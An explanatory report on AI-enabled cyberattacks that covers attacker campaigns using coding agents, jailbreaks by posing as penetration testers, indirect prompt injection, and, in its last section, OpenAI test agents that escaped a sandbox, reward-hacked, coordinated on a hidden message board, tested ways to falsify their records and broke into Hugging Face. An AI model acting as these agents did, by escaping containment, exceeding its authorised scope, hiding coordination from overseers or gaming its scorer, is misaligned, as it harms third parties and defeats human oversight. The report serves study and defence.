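# AI-enabled cyber misuse: whether it is a separate kind of risk, and what safety measures on AI agents do about it

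## AI agents, cyberattacks and the kinds of risk

AI-enabled cyber misuse is the use of artificial intelligence to break into computer systems, steal from them or damage them. Criminals and governments did this for decades without AI. The first AI systems to help them explained techniques or drafted deceptive emails, and a person did the rest. Newer systems can do much of the work themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers now use AI in their operations. It leaves open whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, because other causes could explain the rise.

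### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies these tools, along with memory, standing instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. Bengio and colleagues call it "scaffolding".

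Harrow Freight is an invented haulage firm with 200 employees. Its IT manager asks an agent to find out why the nightly backup keeps failing. The harness sends the model this request and a list of the tools it may use. The model outputs a line of text that names a tool and instructs it to show last night's backup log. The harness runs the instruction on Harrow's server and adds the output to the model's input. The log shows that a disk is full, so the model next outputs an instruction to list the largest files. This loop of acting and reading the result continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it, which may be after four rounds or several thousand.

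The IT manager does not have to look at any of the rounds in between. This makes an agent convenient, but Bengio and colleagues also count it as a danger, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. However, each of the model's actions must pass through the harness, where Harrow can record, limit or forbid it. An agent without a network connection should not be able to attack anyone else's network.

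A sandbox is a closed-off environment meant to let an agent work without touching anything outside. Models sometimes escape, and developers now test how often theirs do. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its newest model less likely to escape than earlier models, though the harness can still fail as a barrier.

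### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Most intrusions at a company like Harrow would pass through four stages.

During **reconnaissance**, the intruder finds out which of Harrow's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, who works at the company and how it forms its email addresses. Much of this information is public.

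**First access.** One common way in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that allows someone to do what its makers never intended. The website where Harrow's customers track their deliveries, for example, may run an old program with such a flaw. To use the flaw, the intruder needs an exploit, which is code or a sequence of inputs that turns it into access. Once the program's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, which fixes the flaw for anyone who installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so even a company that installs every update promptly has no patch against it. The other common way in is to use a stolen credential, which requires no software flaw. A credential is a password, digital key or similar proof of identity. If a Harrow clerk types a password into a fake login page, the intruder can log in as the clerk.

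**Wider access.** The clerk's account gives the intruder access to the clerk's email and one shared folder. The intruder then moves from machine to machine, searching for more credentials and weaknesses, until they gain an account with administrator rights over the whole network.

**Theft or damage.** The intruder then copies the payroll records and customer contracts, or encrypts the servers and demands a ransom for the key. A patient intruder may instead leave a hidden way to return later.

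Help with one stage of a cyberattack is of little use to an attacker who then gets stuck at the next, so the step from finding a vulnerability to using it attracts much attention. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most worried that the model could not only find complex vulnerabilities but also turn them into the building blocks of exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

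The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to test whether models can chain the steps of an attack together. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these ranges as simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines and vulnerabilities into a sequence that a model must work through by itself. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company from start to finish. A newer version then cleared all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. However, the attacker already has a foothold in the network when the ranges begin, so they measure the later stages of an intrusion but not the initial break-in.

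AI models' cyber abilities have also improved faster than researchers estimated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of leading models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks on their own, because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Results on the ranges made that conclusion out of date within months.

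By late 2026 the strongest models can do the work of a skilled security specialist, at least on many targets. Anthropic's newest, presented on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is a single model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. Kovacs reports that it is better at discovering vulnerabilities than earlier versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest description of what such a model can do. According to the card, "with the right tools and access" GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which places it at "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's own scale. An outside test supports the direction of this claim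 and gives some idea of its limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

### Dual use and uplift

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find the weaknesses in Harrow Freight's tracking website and prove that one of them would let an outsider in. The sender may be a penetration tester, whom Harrow pays to attack its systems so that it can repair them before a real intruder arrives. The sender may equally be a criminal. Both want the same work done in the same order, and both could type the same request. Only the tester has Harrow's permission, but that permission depends on a contract outside the conversation, and the criminal can always claim to have it.

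Like most security skills, these are dual use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the example of identifying a vulnerability, which helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it first. A provider that blocks every such request therefore also blocks the tester. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders. They also note that attackers can use whatever works, while operators of critical systems need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and no standard method yet exists for providing that assurance.

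Anthropic tries to cope with this by using two names for one model. This approach depends on the public version keeping its safeguards, which some users will try to bypass. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. It may take a single message or a long conversation in which the user adjusts each attempt based on the model's last answer.

The harm from a failed safeguard depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with other available tools. If a free scanning program would have found the flaw in Harrow's website anyway, an agent that finds it only saves the attacker some time. If an attacker needs an exploit that only a specialist could write, and the agent writes it for a novice, the uplift is large. Researchers can measure this with an uplift study, which compares the results of people who attempt a task with the AI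 system to a baseline, such as the results of people who have only the internet.

Developers have based most of their safety thresholds for cyber capabilities on this idea. The Frontier Model Forum reviewed its members' policies and found two recurring tests: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from end to end without human intervention. The first test is imprecise. Companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but nobody has settled how much that is, or how to compare many novices who are each slightly more dangerous than before with one attacker who can now carry out a very large attack. The policies also focus on unskilled attackers and mostly leave out skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum concedes that these groups may be capable of the greatest harm.

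The idea of uplift starts to fit less well with the second test. A novice who supplies only a target's name and the wish to do harm gains an enormous amount of ability from the agent. But an agent that can do the rest of the attack could also do it without the novice.

### Where the harmful goal comes from

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI systems, and they include cyberattacks here, along with fraud, manipulation and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions occur when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, from unreliability to a loss of human control. Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI across society, and their examples are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices. They add that the categories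 can overlap and don't cover every risk. That caveat matters a good deal for cyberattacks, because an attack on Harrow Freight by an AI agent could begin in at least three ways.

In a human-initiated attack, the harmful goal comes from a malicious user, a person who directs an AI agent to do harm. For example, the user tells the agent to get into Harrow's network and copy the payroll records. This is misuse in the ordinary sense. It is still misuse when the person does little of the work, as in an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which AI did 80 to 90 percent.

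An agent-initiated attack is one that an agent begins in order to complete some other task, without a person ordering it. For example, a software company might ask an agent to test a new program against realistic delivery data, and the agent, finding none, might break into Harrow's server to get some. No person intended to harm Harrow. The attack results from misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people who built it or gave it its task, so it counts as a malfunction. Developers no longer treat this as a remote possibility. OpenAI imposed strict controls on its own training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

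The last case fits neither category well. A hijacked agent serves an honest user but follows instructions planted by an outsider. Harrow's accounts department asks an agent to summarise the week's invoices, and one invoice contains a line telling the agent to send the customer list to an unfamiliar address. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is a victim. A person intended the harm, which suggests misuse, but the agent also failed at its job by obeying the wrong party. Developers have made this failure rarer without eliminating it. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23, which still means a failure on roughly one query in 480. An agent that reads thousands of documents from strangers could fail this way quite soon.

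Harrow loses the same records in all three cases, and the agent may take the same steps to reach them. OpenAI accordingly describes its protections for GPT-6 Astra as guarding against harmful cyber actions "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, notes that some developers' policies separate deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards. The three categories do not settle whether attacks that people direct through AI agents are a separate kind of risk, distinct both from ordinary hacking and from attacks that an agent starts itself. It also matters to every company in Harrow's position how well the measures that providers and operators now rely on work: refusals, automated filters, restricted access, monitoring and limits on what an agent is allowed to reach.

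## What AI agents change in attacks that people direct

Ordinary hacking already relies on automation. An intruder who wanted to rob Harrow Freight in 2020 could run one free program to scan its website for known flaws and another to guess passwords. But a person still had to read the results, work out which ones mattered and decide what to type next, which limited them to a few companies at a time. AI agents can now do that work too. How much this changes attacks depends on what attackers have managed to do with agents in practice.

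### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for espionage. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

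The group had built a harness that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, as real penetration testers would. Most of the tools were standard ones that anyone can download, including network scanners and password crackers, and the group's own programming went mainly into connecting them.

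Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided at a few later points whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials on further systems, and which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Copying and sorting a database took the agent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. At that rate, a person works about one minute for every 25 that the agent works, and can supervise several intrusions at once.

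The 80 to 90 percent figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second, and could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators planned the campaign elsewhere or did some of the work by hand, their share of the work was larger than the figure implies.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its findings, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

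### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so it gives a better picture of what attackers usually do with AI than a single campaign can. The study leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify, so it probably overrepresents people who made some progress with their plans before losing access.

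They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups these methods, which it calls techniques, under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting in or avoiding detection. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations.

Most of these people used AI to prepare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 accounts (67 percent) used it to write malware (software made to do harm). Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. An operation like GTG-1002, in which agents did both, was therefore unusual.

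Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also devised the score itself, and it measures how worrying a case is, so working malware that nobody ever used can still score highly. What people asked for shifted in the same direction, but less sharply. Searches for user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 percent, while phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get in, fell by 8.6 percent.

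Security analysts used to judge attackers partly by how many techniques they used, because each one took time to learn. This is a poor guide to attackers who use AI. The least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, which means the number of techniques explains only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

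Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because of its harness, which let the agent move from one stage of an attack to the next and choose its own next step. ATT&CK has no entry for this. An analyst can use the catalogue to record that an intruder used a technique, but not that the intruder used it against many targets at once. The argument is a little circular, since the score rises with the model's contribution and an attacker who delegates everything will tend to score highly. The technique count fails regardless, because anyone can now ask for a technique they never learned.

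### Three operations from 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had found other groups working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but gives no formula for them. In the three cases below, speed is the time a step takes, scale is the number of victims or records one operation handles, and depth is how far the attackers get into a victim's systems and what they can do with what they find there. All three groups used Anthropic's ordinary models and did not have access to Mythos or Fable.

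The first group, GTG-20006, appears to be Russian. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, security companies' name for a Russian state espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. A person chose each target and revised the written instructions that guided the agents. The agents set up websites, sent phishing emails, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

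When a security company identifies a piece of malware, it can send its customers a signature, a pattern by which their software will recognise it, and the attackers then have to replace the malware. GTG-20006 had automated the replacement, which changes how fast attackers can respond. Anthropic does not say how long a rebuild took, and says only that such attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". The group also worked at scale, taking more than 300,000 identity records from one government authority in North Africa. The depth of its work shows most clearly in its theft of the development software for a drone's vision system, where it spent several days working out the product's design, its suppliers and the details of a model that the maker had not announced. A state intelligence service with enough staff could already have done all of this, so AI mainly saved labour here.

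ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several operators who seemed to be its affiliates. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. These operators typically gave an agent a general goal, such as seeing what a stolen credential would open. The agent then explored the victim's systems, wrote whatever programs it needed and kept trying until it was done. People reviewed the results and used them for extortion or sold them. Some operators also ran their agents on AI access keys stolen from victims.

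One of these intrusions went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep a user signed in, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Agents seem to have added more depth to these attacks than to those of the Russian spies. Such thieves used to depend on finding something they recognised. According to Anthropic, these operators often may not have understood the systems they were robbing and left the details to the agent.

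The last group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies. The members built the automated workflows, used their output and took a direct part in some intrusions, all against victims in China. Their agents searched for new vulnerabilities in network and security products at all hours, even when the members were away. An agent would study a product's code and suggest where a flaw might be. The workflow then produced an exploit, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it if it failed.

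The lab test addresses a problem that had troubled GTG-1002. If the agent imagines a flaw that isn't there, the exploit fails in the test, so no person has to catch the mistake. One such workflow produced more than a dozen zero-days in a month. Anthropic calls these only "possible", but it also reports that the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major product for detecting intruders. Finding such flaws normally takes a specialist, so the uplift in depth was real. The scale was also large for a few people. In addition to the 50 targets, they had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule from military, government and other websites.

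One of the two students had already interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations, so they were not both novices.

### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable it has found and not typical misuse. They show what attackers can do with agents, but not how often they do it. The company cannot see what the same people do with other models, and it often cannot know what happened to the stolen data. Some details also rest on the attackers' word, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates' claim that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. An agent may also exaggerate its success in the records that the provider's investigators read. Anthropic also sells these models, including to defenders, and has an interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant.

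A larger gap is the lack of a baseline. Measuring uplift requires comparing attacks with and without agents, and nobody can rerun the ShinyHunters thefts without them. The company's claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

Investigators who start from the victim's side can supply some of the missing information. The Swiss authorities confirmed their first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Microsoft traced an intrusion at an internet provider to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The intruder planted hidden access on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three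 Peer Servers*, 2026). Google's investigators found a criminal whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). The speeds in Anthropic's cases therefore do not look like an artefact of one company's reporting.

OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a person who had an AI run attacks by itself, which failed because the AI could not get past the victims' login checks. The same person then succeeded by hand, with conventional methods. The case is valuable because failures rarely make the news.

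The widest count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents*, one of two trackers that the security writer Daniel Miessler built and presented in November 2026 (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By November 17 it listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. AI assisted a person in 197, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two groups together rose steeply, from 16 percent of the attacks listed for 2025 (13 of 80) to 45 percent of those for 2026 (79 of 177). Some of that rise may reflect changes in reporting, because the tracker counts published accounts and security companies now have strong reasons to look for an AI angle. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers.

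### The argument that AI only speeds up ordinary crime

Many security specialists doubt that AI-enabled attacks are a new kind of threat. Jiwon Lim makes their case in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Lim argues that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and easier to use, which is "a change in timelines, not in type". The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by adversaries who use AI in 2025 than in 2024, but most of the attacks used methods that defenders already knew.

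In 2025, 82 percent of detected intrusions involved no malware. Many intruders logged in with stolen credentials, which requires no sophisticated exploit. AI helps them steal credentials by writing more effective phishing emails. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than on traditional ones.

Lim also argues that moderately skilled attackers gain the most. Governments with elite hackers could already do most of what AI offers, and beginners cannot tell when its output is wrong. Moderately skilled groups can spot the errors and use AI to make up for a lack of staff. Lim's examples, taken from CrowdStrike, are North Korea's hackers and Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organisations.

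Lim also thinks autonomous attacks have been rare so far, and considers the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. In that breach, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and refine exploits quickly, but directed every stage personally. Lim worries that companies preparing for attacks invented by AI will neglect routine tasks such as installing patches and protecting passwords.

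The cases support much of this. Anthropic writes that the attacks in its September collection involved familiar methods (stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched equipment) and that none depended on an entirely new technique. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks tracked attackers whose autonomous agents used standard tools, though the agents left distinctive traces. In *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, Paganini (2026) likewise found that AI helped the attackers expand their operations but that old systems and weak security remained key. The people in the September cases also fit Lim's middle tier fairly well. They include a student who had completed an internship and an experienced extortionist, both more capable than the unskilled attackers developers tend to have in mind when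 they write safety policies.

Two of Lim's claims no longer hold. One was that AI was not generating zero-day exploits at scale. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The Changsha group's workflow searched continuously for zero-day flaws. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how many of them AI found, so it is at most suggestive evidence against Lim's claim.

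The other claim was that autonomous attacks are "largely aspirational". Google's quarterly reports show how quickly that changed. In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described gains in productivity. In May, Google wrote of AI use on an industrial scale. In November, it announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold" because of an operation by Russian-speaking attackers, which Google believes is the first that AI ran from end to end.

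*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the hackers' system compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred the flaw from the difference, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. The data it gathered pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. People had still built and started the system, so this was a human-initiated attack like the others.

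Automation of this kind is often clumsy. Google says such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. After the makers of PHP, a common programming language for websites, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto notes that most did not work and had probably come from AI. These failures offer defenders only limited reassurance, because an attacker who can try hundreds of exploits with almost no effort needs only one that works.

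Lim could accept all of this and keep the main point. Attackers studied patches to find the flaws behind them long before AI, and a zero-day is the same kind of flaw whether a person or an agent discovers it. The remaining dispute is whether using existing methods this much faster, and against this many victims, counts as a separate kind of risk.

### Whether a difference of degree is enough

If a separate kind of risk requires a new way of breaking in, Lim is right that agents have not created one. But people also classify risks to decide how to respond to them, and some defences work only while attackers are slow or few.

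Suppose Harrow installs its updates every Friday. This routine is sensible as long as attackers need two weeks to turn a patch into a working exploit. If an automated system can do it in a few hours, a patch released on Monday leaves Harrow exposed for most of the week. The defence has stopped working even though neither the flaw nor the attack is of a new type. The signatures that security companies issue against known malware also become less useful once agents can rebuild the malware.

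Cost has a similar effect. A firm of Harrow's size was probably never worth a week of a skilled intruder's time. Anthropic argues that agents make attacks cheaper while leaving the possible profit about the same, so targets that used to be marginal become worth attacking. Defenders have no matching supply of labour. Some security companies have had to turn victims away after a surge in incidents, according to a Reuters story summarised in December by Sasayama (2026) on the Japanese security site Codebook.

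Older forms of automation, such as scanning programs and ransomware kits rented by the month, also made crime cheaper, but agents can carry on when they meet something their author did not foresee. Attackers used to have to choose between reaching many victims and getting far into each, because a scanner can try a million companies but stops at anything unfamiliar, while a skilled intruder can make sense of only one or two unfamiliar networks at a time. The ShinyHunters affiliates did not have to make that choice, which is the best reason to think that the difference between agents and older automation is more than one of degree.

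A category defined simply by the use of AI would still be useless. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that, according to Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, all attackers can now be assumed to use AI in some capacity. If so, "AI-enabled attack" will soon mean the same as "attack". A narrower definition works better. It covers attacks in which a person supplies the goal and an agent carries out most of the intrusion, choosing its own steps. GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates fit this definition. Most of the 832 banned accounts don't, because their owners were ordinary hackers with a better tool for writing malware. The Russian spies are a borderline case because they left the execution to agents but kept closer control over whom to attack.

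Some of the worst attacks fall outside the definition. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate questions, and it reports that people directed every step in several of its most serious cases. People also directed every step of the Mexican breach. A company or government that watched only for autonomous agents would miss some of the most damaging intrusions.

The narrower category does identify a new place to intervene, the model provider's servers. An ordinary intruder's tools run on the intruder's own computer, where nobody else can switch them off. An agent built on a commercial model has to send each step to the provider, perhaps thousands of times in one attack, and the provider can refuse the requests, monitor them or close the account. GTG-1002's operators had to deceive Claude before it would begin. Attackers can avoid this control by running a model on their own machines, and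 the Russian-speaking group that Google found used some such models. Even so, for anyone who builds or regulates AI systems, attacks that people direct through agents are different enough from ordinary hacking to need their own measures. For Harrow's IT manager, they are mostly familiar break-ins that come sooner after each patch and target firms once considered too small to bother with.

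## Attacks by AI agents that no person ordered

The Russian spies, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Changsha group all decided to steal from someone and used AI agents to do it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to or knew they were doing it. This is the best-documented attack initiated by AI agents so far, because both companies published accounts of it and outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

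### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to write an exploit that retrieves a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. The agent may attack only that program, and only through that vulnerability. On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that stop ordinary customers from hacking. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can use.

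The agents got out through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software. They then broke into Hugging Face using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in the company's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. They also took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a first foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

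Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. It had analysed the attack with an open-weight model because commercial models refused much of the work. On July 17 OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies established that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

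OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that the agents were leaving one another messages, and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the software service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

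### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI traces the attack partly to habits its models picked up in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a specific update date and hour, but the website offered no way to set them. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

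ExploitGym gave the agents many reasons to try something similar. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Some of these are probably impossible, because the vulnerability the agent must use cannot lead to the flag. The agents rarely gave up where a less persistent model would have stopped, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start testing the limits of the sandbox. The 198 unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the test but made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

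Each agent was meant to work alone, without communicating with the others. But they all fetched software from the same service, and some found they could leave notes there for others to read. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalized this to channels they found themselves.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated this message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents that used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

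The board also changed the agents' goals. An agent that arrived with one hopeless task found others already organised into teams, and often adopted their goals. One agent with a large allowance of working time handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the group. When the attack began, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then established on the board quickly joined in.

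OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need of stolen answers. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating, and they hoped files on Hugging Face would help them get past this check. OpenAI had not installed one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they generated, without the break-in.

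The evidence on the agents' motives is rough. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. Nobody checked these classifications in detail, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. But other evidence also points to the scorer. Around 7 percent of the agents whose records the investigators read had tested ways to falsify those records.

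The models write out their reasoning before they act, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task, so ignorance does not explain it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents held back. One recognised the others' activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to use a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers, though it went on using credentials it had no right to. Agents also dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it could amount to manipulating a real person. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that such hesitation "very rarely" limited what the agents did.

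The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They concede that it made errors and tended to describe the agents too charitably. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of reward hacking in training relies on OpenAI's own statements.

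The scale of the July attack may have been a fluke, but agents have shown the behaviour that led to it in other cases too. This makes it harder to accept OpenAI's view that the incident was an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. OpenAI's own timeline includes two other cases. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of the software service again. In September, OpenAI confirmed another case, in which agents doing web research had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board and left about 18,000 posts there, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

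### Anthropic's hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations, and the company found a fourth in August. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected, so they did not have to escape to reach those systems. Each agent worked alone, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

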